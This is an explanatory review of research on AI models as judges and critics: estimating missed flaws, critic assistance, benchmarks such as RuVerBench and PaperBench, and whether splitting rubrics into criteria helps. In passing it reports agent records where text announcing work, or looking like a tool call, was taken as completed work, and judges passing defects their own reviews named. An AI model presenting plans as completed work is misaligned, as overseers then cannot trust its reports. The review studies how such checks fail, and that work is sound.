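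Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a program and a second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws in the program, the total is about 20. The formula is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it | Total |
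|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| First reviewer missed it | 4 | 4 (estimated) | 8 (estimated) |
| Total | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 (estimated) |

Together, the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 of the estimated 20 flaws, so about 4 remain. A judge can use this method by treating the report as one reviewer and its own search as the other. If the report lists 12 flaws and the judge finds 10, with 6 in common, the 4 flaws that only the judge found are enough to show that the report is incomplete. The judge can also estimate that the report contains about 60% of the flaws (12 of 20).

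The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. It would be 24 if the reviewers had 5 flaws in common instead of 6, and about 17 if they had 7. If they had none in common, the formula would divide by zero. A corrected version adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 142 for two reviewers who find 12 and 10 flaws with none in common. That estimate is too uncertain to use as a count, but it suggests that many flaws remain unfound. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates.

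A more serious problem is that reviewers tend to find the same flaws. Say the program also contains 10 subtle flaws that neither reviewer can see. Their lists and the overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30. The reviewers think they have found 80% of the flaws when they have found 53%.

This can also happen when the flaws are merely hard to find. Suppose a program has 10 easy flaws, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 11 flaws, and about 8 of those will be found by both, nearly all of them easy. The estimate will be about 15, half of the true total. Since the reviewers have found about 14 between them, they will seem to be almost finished.

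*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) provides evidence that model reviewers overlap in this way. A model read 110 short programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. A single reading caught an average of 10.7% of them. If all the defects were equally easy to see and the readings were independent, eight readings would together catch about 60%. They caught 30.0%, because later readings mostly caught the same programs again.

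Using different models helped, but twenty readings by models from three families still missed 57 of the 110 programs, and forty readings by six families missed 32. Some of these misses may not be the reviewers' fault. Two model raters judged that for 44 of the 57, the specification didn't determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required. In those cases, more searching can't establish what the program should do, so someone has to ask whoever wrote the specification.

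More elaborate versions of capture–recapture allow for bugs that differ in how easy they are to find, reviewers who differ in ability, or both. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the versions by which of these differences they allow for. But none of them can count flaws that no reviewer could have found, because those flaws don't appear in the data.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on logins and the other on file storage, their lists will overlap little even if both are thorough. Invented flaws also raise the estimate, because each one lengthens a list without adding to the overlap, so the judge has to confirm the findings before counting them. If the reviewers covered the same ground and their findings are real, an estimate well above the number found is a good reason to keep searching. An estimate close to the number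 found is much weaker evidence that the search is finished, since two reviewers with the same blind spots would produce it too.

### Asking a second model what is missing

Another approach, called critique assistance, is to have a second model look for omissions and let the judge check the ones it reports. Confirming an omission is easier than finding one.

OpenAI researchers developed model-written critiques to help human judges. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique summaries, and people found more flaws in the summaries when they had the critiques. In 2024, OpenAI applied the method to code with a model called CriticGPT, which caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

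Invented flaws remain a problem. In Dong's tests, the eight readings caught 30.0% of the defective programs but also raised a serious objection to 16.0% of the correct ones. The twenty readings by three families caught 48.2% of the defective programs but objected to 36.0% of the correct ones. Using more critics therefore finds more omissions but also gives the judge more false ones to rule out.

A critic can also invent omissions because it misunderstands what the work was supposed to include. Dong had a model review scientific programs that each carried out one step of a larger research problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, the critic objected to 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a single step didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the instructions around the step, objections to correct programs fell to 36.0%,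 while the critic still caught 72.8% of the defective ones. In a sample of 20 of the remaining objections, some pointed to real differences between the program and its instructions, and others to contradictions within the instructions.

If the judge can test each claim that something is missing, a false claim only wastes time. For security flaws, the judge can often try to reproduce the problem. With the tool in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, a security researcher would read at most 310 findings to identify 39 expected vulnerabilities, or about 8 per vulnerability. VulTrial, a tool in the same comparison, needed only 3.3 findings per vulnerability but identified just 21. When the judge can't test the claims, for instance when they are about considerations missing from a research plan, it may start failing complete answers because it believes the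 critic.

Telling the critic to report only what it is sure of doesn't solve this, because a cautious critic also reports fewer real flaws. Airbnb instructed the models reviewing code changes to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm. Sonnet 4.6 reported nothing in 74% of the cases it missed there, although it had usually read a good deal of code. In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 both noticed code that bypassed a permission check. Sonnet described it as an unconventional way of writing code, while GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could use it to act on another user's behalf. A judge is more likely to recognise a flaw from GPT-5.5's description.

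The judge also has to act on what the critic tells it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) had Claude models review plausible but wrong code changes and decide whether to accept them. In one setting, Haiku accepted 28 wrong changes, and its own review named the defect in 16 of them. Requiring the judge to rule on each objection separately would at least prevent it from skipping one without comment.

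When the critic names nothing, the judge learns only that this critic found nothing. A critic from a different company may be less likely to share the blind spots of the model that did the work, but Dong's comparison doesn't settle whether such a critic is better at noticing what is missing. Dong replaced the outside critic with a stronger model from the company whose model had written the programs, and the share of defective programs caught over eight readings fell by 26.4 percentage points. But the replacement also objected to far fewer correct programs, and when Dong counted minor objections as well as serious ones, it caught 59.1% of defective programs, against 34.5% for the outside critic. The two critics also ran with different sampling settings.

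## "The requirement was met": research reports and coding agents

Anyone who can follow a log can check whether a coding agent read each file before editing it. But the log may run to 180 turns of commands, errors and repairs, and a single edit to a file the agent hasn't read is enough to fail the criterion. Still, the log contains all the evidence the judge needs, whereas nothing in the text of a security report shows that it has left out a flaw.

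Peng and colleagues built their benchmark, RuVerBench, from 2,458 criteria of this kind, 1,615 for research reports and 843 for the records of coding agents. They removed criteria that depended on missing outside information, so judging the rest takes more reading than expertise. Two groups labelled every criterion independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers then rechecked the disagreements. The labelling was slow even for people, taking about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per criterion.

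### How well judges read long records

On research reports, the best of 18 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. On coding records, GPT-5.4 came first with 89.4%. Plain accuracy would be misleading for the coding records, because the agents had met 83% of the criteria and a judge that passed everything would score 83%.

The human labellers averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records, so the best models did about as well as people. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the official labels came from their verdicts. If both groups made the same mistake, it became the official label, and a model that got the criterion right was marked wrong.

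| Category | What the criteria check | Best judge | Average of 17 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | Structure and presentation | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Reports: numbers | Dates, counts and limits | 93.8% | 90.4% |
| Reports: logic | Reasoning and conditions | 95.7% | 87.8% |
| Reports: facts | Claims and evidence | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Coding: task | The change the user asked for | 86.4% | 81.5% |
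| Coding: planning | Progress and to-do lists | 92.6% | 81.0% |
| Coding: tools | Correct use of tools | 89.7% | 77.1% |
| Coding: rules | System and project rules | 88.9% | 78.6% |

"Best judge" here means Gemini for reports and GPT-5.4 for coding records. The averages leave out the weakest judge, Llama 3.1 8B.

On average, the judges found logic and facts harder than format in research reports, and tools and rules harder than the other categories in coding. The best judges didn't follow this pattern, since logic was Gemini's best category on reports, and GPT-5.4 did worse on whether the agent had done the task than on tools or rules. The averages therefore mostly show where weaker judges fall behind. Only 145 of the coding criteria were unmet, so a difference of a few points between coding categories means little.

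Model judges sometimes grade the records of agents well. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone for users with particular preferences. Its model judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of criteria across 100 records, with a kappa of 0.89. Each record had only one annotator, though, so the test doesn't show how often two people would have agreed.

### Too little evidence, or too much demanded

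Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of leading judges and found two main patterns. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts some of the required evidence as if it were all there. In requirement expansion, the judge demands something that the criterion doesn't ask for.

One criterion, for example, required all the information in a research report to fall between 2019 and 2023. Gemini passed a report that stated this period but used older evidence. Another criterion required a coding agent to combine similar tests into one test that runs on several inputs. GPT-5.4 passed the agent for combining some of them and overlooked the repetitive tests that remained. Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake. It failed an answer that described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, because the answer didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

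The first two criteria apply to the whole output, so a judge can easily mistake partial satisfaction for full satisfaction. A judge checking that a report mentions a filter can stop at the first mention, but it has to read to the end to check that every piece of evidence is recent. If it stops early, it will probably have seen only reasons to pass the report.

Agent records are also hard to judge because agents often announce what they are about to do. RuVerBench warned its human annotators that a plan to do something doesn't show that the agent did it. *OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 positive verdicts on agent runs that the evidence didn't support. Judges had often mistaken plausible text for completed work, including text that only looked like a tool call. A second model reviewed only the positive verdicts that triggered a fixed rule, so the number isn't an error rate and doesn't cover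 answers that judges wrongly failed.

Telling a judge to be stricter can make requirement expansion worse. Peng and colleagues told judges to pass a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely. On coding records, this instruction raised the balanced accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points but lowered that of the stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 points.

Sometimes the criterion is at fault. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their Autorubric framework on chemistry exams, where one rubric had separate criteria for fully and partially explaining the same relationship. On the "partially explains" criterion, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human grader on only 15.6% of 32 answers. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that Gemini gave credit for partial explanations that the grader had rejected. Another likely cause is that the grader ticked only one of the two criteria, so a full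 explanation didn't count as a partial one. The criterion doesn't specify whether it should.

### Hard criteria or different judges?

Peng and colleagues see little overlap between the mistakes of Gemini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, and infer that the judge's profile matters more than the difficulty of the criterion. But whether the overlap is small depends on how much overlap one should expect.

Suppose overlap is the number of criteria two judges both got wrong, divided by the number that at least one of them got wrong. If balanced accuracy is a fair guide to how often each judge is wrong, we can calculate the expected overlap for two extremes.

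| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if mistakes were independent | About 4% | About 7% |
| Observed | 16.1% | 20.6% |
| Expected if difficulty alone decided who was wrong | About 74% | About 80% |

The last row is below 100% because the judges make different numbers of mistakes. Even if a better judge failed only on the hardest criteria, a worse one would also fail on some easier ones.

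The observed overlap is far below that maximum, so the inference is largely right. But it is also three to four times what independent mistakes would produce, so some criteria seem to be hard for all three judges. When one of them is wrong about a research criterion, another is wrong about it roughly 28% of the time, compared with about 7% overall.

A judge also makes some mistakes consistently rather than at random. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the same coding criteria nine times, it was wrong more often than right on 19.8% of them. On those criteria, a single verdict was correct only 10.5% of the time. Another judge may not make the same mistakes.

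The overlap in RuVerBench corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two judges' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means that the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the more accurate frontier judges, even when they came from different companies.

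Other studies have found many more shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models classify items without a rubric, and all nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the criteria where one decision model, Jev, made its most confident mistakes, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

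These results don't contradict the low overlap in RuVerBench. Confident mistakes aren't a random sample of all mistakes, and many of the criteria behind these results asked for a rating of an essay or a conversation. On such criteria, every judge can make the same mistake if the human raters followed conventions that the rubric didn't state.

Shared mistakes are also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Models with similar training may share bad habits, and a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong. RuVerBench rechecked only the labels on which the two human groups disagreed, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be correct verdicts, which would make the true influence of difficulty even smaller.

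Judges can differ just as much on simple criteria. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 criteria for following instructions in chat. On criteria about order, such as whether a list ran from the oldest publication to the newest, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 94.7%. On criteria about format and structure, the accuracy of four judges ranged from 66.8% to 86.1%. None of these criteria takes expertise to check, and once someone has picked out the dates, a short program can check their order.

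Models produced the labels in that benchmark, and people agreed with only 85.0% of 160 sampled labels. Scores above 90% are therefore hard to interpret, but label errors are unlikely to explain a 33-point gap between two judges on the same criteria.

### One criterion at a time

Checking one criterion at a time should help a judge that can apply each criterion but loses track in a long record. The bundling test by Peng and colleagues supports this, since all six judges lost accuracy on coding records once a call held four or five criteria.

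On research reports, the changes were mostly small, and five of the six judges did better with four criteria per call than with three, which suggests a good deal of noise. On coding records, the losses could be large. GLM-5.1, for example, lost 4.9 points with two criteria, 19.3 with three, 23.0 with four and 35.4 with five.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The test used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding criteria, of which perhaps 30 were unmet. Because the score averages over four categories, some very small, one changed verdict could move it by about three points. Some of the loss may come from formatting. A judge given several criteria had to return a structured list of verdicts, and the researchers replaced any response they couldn't read with random verdicts, which pulls accuracy towards 50%.

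Even so, this is good evidence for separate checks. A likely reason for the loss is that the evidence for each criterion is in a different part of the record. The judge has to look for evidence on all five criteria in the same 49,000 tokens, and it can overlook the evidence for one of them.

*RUBRICEVAL* reports a similar effect on much shorter texts. When the judges reasoned before answering, GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% with one criterion per call and 70.4% with the whole checklist. The older Qwen2.5-32B reached 77.4% and 69.9%.

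However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark exaggerates this gain. Four models, including GPT-4.1, first judged whole checklists, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which they disagreed. The same models then judged those criteria one at a time. Where they now agreed, their shared verdict became the label and the criterion went into the easy set. Judging one criterion at a time was therefore bound to score well on that set, and GPT-4.1 was scored against labels that its own earlier verdicts had helped set. On the hard set, where the four still disagreed and two other models settled the label, judging criteria separately improved GPT-4.1's score by only about four points and Qwen's by about five.

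Separate calls and reasoning also brought different judges' scores closer together. Three models judged the same set of responses from a small Qwen model. Their estimates of the share of criteria met ranged from 55% to 80% when they judged whole checklists without reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they reasoned about one criterion at a time.

Each of these comparisons keeps the rubric fixed and changes only how many criteria the judge sees at once. They show that a judge with a long list should check one item at a time, but they don't test whether a list works better than a single overall verdict.

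### Better reports, less agreement

The quality of the work can also affect how hard a criterion is to apply. Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric to grade three research systems on the 931 criteria of ResearcherBench. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, checked each criterion separately. Both gave Gemini DeepResearch the highest average score and Grok3 DeepSearch the lowest.

| System | Agreement, all criteria | Kappa, all criteria | Agreement, core criteria | Kappa, core criteria |
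|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 82.9% | 0.654 | 83.5% | 0.644 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 77.2% | 0.497 | 81.9% | 0.558 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 75.4% | 0.398 | 77.2% | 0.314 |

The judges agreed least on the strongest system, and their kappa was lowest on its core criteria, which carry the most weight. Part of that last drop occurs because two judges that both mark most criteria as met will often agree by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. On core criteria, chance would produce about 67% agreement for Gemini's reports and about 54% for Grok3's. The judges' raw agreement was slightly higher on the core criteria for Gemini's reports than on all criteria for those reports.

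But raw agreement also falls from the weakest system to the strongest, so the difference isn't only arithmetic. One plausible reason is that weak reports often omit a required finding entirely, which any judge can see, while strong reports are more likely to discuss the finding but omit a condition or a comparison. The verdict then depends on how strict the judge is. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini 3 Flash passed the criterion and Claude failed it. Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured its own company's system, because it was even more lenient than Claude towards OpenAI's reports.

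The wording of a criterion gave some indication of whether the judges would disagree. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations, compared with 21.5% of criteria overall. They also disagreed on 21.5% of criteria that only required the report to mention something, even though these sound easy to check.

These disagreements can change the result of a comparison between systems. The two judges ranked the three systems in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions, and about 11 would match by chance. Claude's verdicts put Gemini's system ahead of OpenAI's by a statistically significant margin, and Gemini 3 Flash's did not. The test had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

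### Splitting until an expert needs fifteen minutes

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark in which an AI agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch. It takes splitting unusually far, with 8,316 criteria at the lowest level of the rubrics for its 20 papers. Each rubric is a tree. The top criterion is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions, and the next level has a branch for each contribution. The researchers kept dividing the branches until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each criterion in under 15 minutes.

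The 15-minute cap limits the time per criterion, but grading still requires an expert. With an average of 416 criteria per paper, a grader who needed the full 15 minutes for each would take 104 hours. In practice, experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt.

The rubrics do reduce the expertise needed in other ways. Each took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors, and many criteria include the expected finding. One criterion requires the recorded scores to show that removing a particular term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every setup. To check this, the judge only needs to find the scores and compare them.

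The benchmark also runs the agent's code on a fresh machine before grading, so the judge can read what happened instead of predicting it. Some criteria cover whether the code appears to implement a method correctly, others whether a particular experiment ran, and others whether its results match the paper. Starace and colleagues say it isn't feasible to fully determine whether code is correct without running it. For OpenAI's o1, scores on the code-only version of the benchmark correlated at just 0.48 with scores on the full version.

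The judge checks one criterion at a time, using the paper and the relevant files. When the agent's files are too long to read at once, the judge ranks them by name and reads only the top ten. This makes the search manageable, but the judge will miss the decisive line if it is in a lower-ranked file.

To test the judge, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts.

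| Judge model | Accuracy | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48% | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 83% | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 84% | 0.84 | $830 |

The researchers chose o3-mini as the judge, which got about one criterion in six wrong, or about 70 verdicts on a rubric of average size. The final score is a weighted average, so wrong passes and wrong fails can partly cancel, and the score may be more accurate than the individual verdicts. The errors won't cancel if the judge leans one way, as Gemini 3 Flash did relative to Claude on ResearcherBench.

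These judges date from early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But GPT-4o-mini and o1 used the same small criteria, so the gap between them shows that splitting the task until an expert could check each part quickly didn't make the parts easy for a weak judge. Starace and colleagues also point out that a more reliable judge doesn't need as finely divided a rubric, so the right size for a criterion depends on which model will apply it.

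## One rubric or many checks: direct comparisons

To find out whether splitting helps, researchers can grade the same answers with and without it, then compare both sets of scores with experts' scores. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, did this at RAND, an American research organisation. They tested five ways of using a language model as a judge on four sets of answers that experts had already scored:

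- 235 persuasive essays by school students, scored from 1 to 6;
- 596 replies to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by how far the reply complied;
- 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 points to look for;
- 70 attempts by AI agents to order a DNA sequence, scored from 0 to 6.

In the single-rubric method, the judge reads the answer and the experts' full rubric in one call and returns one score. The list-of-items method suits rubrics that are already lists. The judge marks one item per call as 0 or 1, and a program adds up the marks. Criteria decomposition suits rubrics that describe quality in general terms, like the essay scale. A language model turns the description into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria, the judge scores each sub-criterion, and a program combines the scores using weights. The researchers tuned the weights on 85 answers that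 language models had written and scored.

The remaining two methods change the prompt but still ask for one score. In metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric in more detail. DSPy, an open-source tool, searches for instructions and examples that work well on model-written answers.

The table shows the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale. Each figure is an average over five judge models.

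| Dataset | Single rubric | List of items | Criteria decomposition | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 0.129 | Not tested | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| Harmful requests | 0.119 | Not tested | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| Biology questions | 0.168 | 0.146 | Not tested | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| DNA orders | 0.058 | 0.092 | Not tested | 0.117 | 0.190 |

Dev and colleagues tried criteria decomposition on two datasets, and it did worse than the single rubric for every model on both. They recommend the single rubric as the default. On the harmful requests, decomposition more than doubled the average error, and the difference is too large to be chance for each of the five models. On the essays, the difference is clear for three models, but GPT-4.1's error was about the same either way (0.134 with the single rubric and 0.136 with decomposition).

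The list of items reduced the error on the biology questions for the three smaller models, most for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155), and raised it slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Small models may struggle with many items at once, which would fit Peng and colleagues' finding that judges lose accuracy when one call holds several criteria. On the DNA orders, the list raised the error for all five models, but with only 70 attempts, the margins of error overlap for each model.

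The report's headline figure is that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure comes from a comparison with weaker judge models that used the same rubric, so it doesn't measure the effect of splitting the rubric into separate checks.

The five judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers left out reasoning models because of their cost and less reproducible answers. The gaps may therefore be different for current judges. The comparison with non-experts was small, with three people per dataset. GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 percentage points lower than the three administrative assistants' error. On the biology questions, its lead over the three research assistants was not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between graders.

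### When the split rubric asks for something else

A decomposed rubric should have the same requirements as the original, but RAND's published example for the essays adds one. One of its four sub-criteria (the tested version had six) scores the use of "evidence from source texts". The original scale doesn't mention source texts, and the non-expert graders were told that the essays didn't need any. A judge that followed this sub-criterion would mark down good essays for lacking evidence that nobody had asked the students to provide. The method includes a human review of each tree, but the reviewers made no changes.

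The tree also combines its parts differently. On the original scale, an essay gets the lowest score if it has one or more severe flaws, such as grammatical errors pervasive enough to keep interfering with the meaning. In the tree, language and mechanics together have a weight of 0.08, while structure and coherence have 0.49. An essay that scores 1 on language and mechanics and 5 on everything else gets a weighted average of about 4.7.

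Tuning the weights on model-written essays didn't prevent this. With six sub-criteria, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 0.090 on the model-written essays but 0.142 on the real ones. Some of that gap may be because the model-written essays were easier to grade, since the researchers kept only those where two models agreed on the score.

Metaprompting is a useful contrast, because its rewritten essay rubric also separates five qualities, from the argument to the grammar. But the judge considers them in one call, and the rubric combines them with minimum levels instead of a weighted average. The average error was 0.135, close to the single rubric's 0.129. On the essays, then, listing separate qualities did little harm in itself, and the extra error from decomposition more likely came from scoring them separately or averaging the scores. (The large error for DSPy may have a simpler cause. The published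 prompt asks for a score from 1 to 4, although the scale runs to 6.)

Averaging is an even worse fit for the harmful requests, because the original rubric has conditions that override everything else. For example, a harmful reply that doesn't do what the user asked does not count at all. If a decomposed rubric also gives points for other qualities, a reply that should score 0 will still earn some. This could explain why the error doubled, but the report prints the tree only for the essays.

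Neither dataset provides much evidence about criteria that the judge can't reliably check, because grading these answers takes little specialist knowledge. The rubric for harmful requests even accepts code that contains errors, so the judge doesn't have to work out whether the code runs. RAND's results show that splitting a rubric into separate checks can worsen a judgement that the model could already make fairly well.

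### Splitting criteria until they separate the answers

JudgeBench is harder, because the judge has to pick the correct answer from a pair written by the same model. Shen and colleagues used 350 pairs, all written by GPT-4o. With no rubric, GPT-4o picked the correct answer 55.6% of the time. When it judged using criteria it had written from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%.

They blame generic criteria for adding noise, but noise alone would pull accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Ties are one possible cause. If the criteria are that an answer "addresses the question" and "explains its reasoning", both answers will often meet them all and get the same score, so the rubric picks neither. A rubric that ties on a fifth of the pairs and is right on 54% of the rest would be correct on about 43% of all pairs. Accuracy would also fall below 50% if incorrect answers met the criteria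 more often than correct ones.

Their own method, called Recursive Rubric Decomposition, is designed to avoid both problems. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the question and eight sample answers, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. The method checks which sample answers meet each criterion. If more than two do, the criterion is too broad, and the model breaks it into narrower ones.
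3. A filter removes criteria that favour answers by a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over answers by GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. The final criteria get weights that count groups of correlated criteria for less.

On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria grows from 7.4 to about 20.

The case for adding criteria rests on a bound on the judge's error. For *m* equally good criteria with equal weights, the chance of choosing the wrong answer is at most

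exp(−*m*μ² / (2σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ])).

Here μ is how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, σ² is the noise in its verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between the noise in different criteria. If ρ is 0, every new criterion lowers the bound. If ρ is 0.2, 20 criteria are equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones and 7 are equivalent to about 3.2, so the correlation removes most of the benefit of the extra 13.

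The bound also requires μ to be above zero. If the judge can't answer the question and a criterion is just as hard, the judge's verdict on that criterion is close to a guess and μ is close to zero, so adding more criteria of that kind won't help.

The next table shows the accuracy of two judges. The human preferences cover about 10,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

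| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 405B | Human preferences, GPT-4o | Human preferences, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
| Criteria from the question alone | 42.9% | 41.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Criteria from the question and sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
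| Recursive decomposition, correlation-based weights | 73.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

The full method beat no rubric in all four columns, whereas criteria written in one pass from sample answers did so in only one. The 73.3% may be slightly too high, because stopping after 15 rejections gave the best result on this same benchmark. But other stopping points gave 71.4% to 73.1%, so the choice made little difference.

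The source of the sample answers mattered much more. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 72.4% when the samples came only from Gemini and 62.3% when they came only from GPT-4o, so more than half of the 17.7-point gain over no rubric depended on having another model's answers. With GPT-4o's own samples and equal weights, accuracy was 57.4%. That is 1.8 points better than no rubric, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 350 pairs.

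Shen and colleagues suggest that the rubric writer benefits from seeing different styles of reasoning. Another explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer reasoning model, answers more of these questions correctly, so criteria based on its samples include more correct answers and the rubric works partly as an answer key. Showing GPT-4o the same Gemini answers without any criteria, and asking for one overall verdict, could help to tell whether the criteria are needed at all. If accuracy still rose to about 70%, most of the gain would have come from the samples and not from splitting the judgment into criteria.

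The method also worked better than a judge's overall verdicts for training models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, and tested it on BiGGen Bench, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. It scored 77.9% before training, 78.5% after training on overall verdicts, 79.2% with criteria written in one pass from sample answers, and 82.8% with the full method. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0%, 66.3%, 66.9% and 71.1%, in the same order. BiGGen Bench grades with criteria specific to each task, which may favour models trained with detailed rubrics.

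### Criteria from lawyers' answers

Any outside knowledge in Shen and colleagues' method comes from another model, whereas DeCE, a method developed at the information company Thomson Reuters, gets it from lawyers. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) used 224 questions about American law. Lawyers wrote a reference answer to each question and separated the information an answer must contain from information that is only helpful.

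The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scores an answer in two ways. For coverage, it turns the required information into criteria and checks which of them the answer meets. For accuracy, it breaks the answer into separate claims and checks which of them the reference answer supports. In an example about medical malpractice in Minnesota, the answer meets 3 of 4 criteria and has support for 4 of its 6 claims, so coverage is 0.75 and accuracy 0.67. The two combine into a score called F2, which gives coverage more influence:

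F2 = 5 × accuracy × coverage / (4 × accuracy + coverage).

The Minnesota answer gets 0.73.

DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with experts' scores, compared with 0.35 when the same judge model gave a single grade from 0 to 4. The judge had the lawyers' reference answer in both cases, so access to the law can't explain the difference.

The way the experts graded can explain much of DeCE's advantage in that comparison, because they also scored coverage and accuracy separately. When experts gave one overall grade instead, the single-grade method agreed with them better than DeCE did.

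| Judge's method | Correlation with experts' F2 scores | Correlation with experts' overall grades |
|---|---|---|
| DeCE | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Single grade | 0.35 | 0.59 |

Each method agreed best with experts who had graded in the same way. The columns aren't fully comparable, because the first covers 100 answers by five models and the second covers only GPT-4o's answers. Only one expert graded each answer, so agreement between experts can't be measured. Still, given the reversal, the 0.78 supports splitting only if the experts' split scores are a better standard than their overall grades. An overall grade can reflect things that a count of criteria misses, such as one serious mistake that makes the rest of the advice useless.

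Other methods that split the judgement did worse than DeCE, even with the same reference answers. RAGChecker, which also breaks answers into claims, had scores that correlated at 0.38 with the experts' F2 scores. It treats every claim as equally important, while DeCE bases coverage only on what the attorneys marked as required. This suggests that choosing the right criteria matters more than having many of them. But the experts also scored coverage by checking which criteria an answer met, so the comparison favours DeCE.

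Turning the reference answers into criteria took little extra legal work. Experts reviewed all 979 criteria, left 87% unchanged, revised 117, rejected 7 and added 20. One revision shifted legal work to the judge. The original criterion asked whether the response cited either of two named Massachusetts cases, which any judge can check by looking for the names. The revised version also accepts "another relevant case establishing municipal liability principles". It no longer penalises a good answer for citing a different case, but the judge now has to know whether that case establishes those principles.

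### Knowledge, coverage and combination

Splitting could succeed or fail in these experiments depending on whether the criteria supply knowledge the judge lacked, how well they cover what matters, and how well the formula combines the verdicts. Isolating the effect of one factor requires holding the others fixed, which few of the comparisons do.

| Comparison | Judge's knowledge | What the criteria cover | How verdicts combine |
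|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: decomposition or single rubric | Nearly the same | Different | Different |
| RAND: list of items or single rubric, biology questions | Same | Same | Nearly the same |
| Shen: samples from Gemini or from GPT-4o | Different | Different | Same |
| Shen: correlation-based or equal weights | Same | Same | Different |
| DeCE or a single grade | Nearly the same | Different | Different |

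The effect of how scores are combined is the easiest to see. With the same criteria, correlation-based weights improved accuracy by 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights. This gain is useful but too small to explain the 24-point difference on JudgeBench between criteria that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone and those it wrote after seeing sample answers. RAND's essay weights suggest that a poor formula may hurt more than a good one helps, but RAND changed the criteria at the same time.

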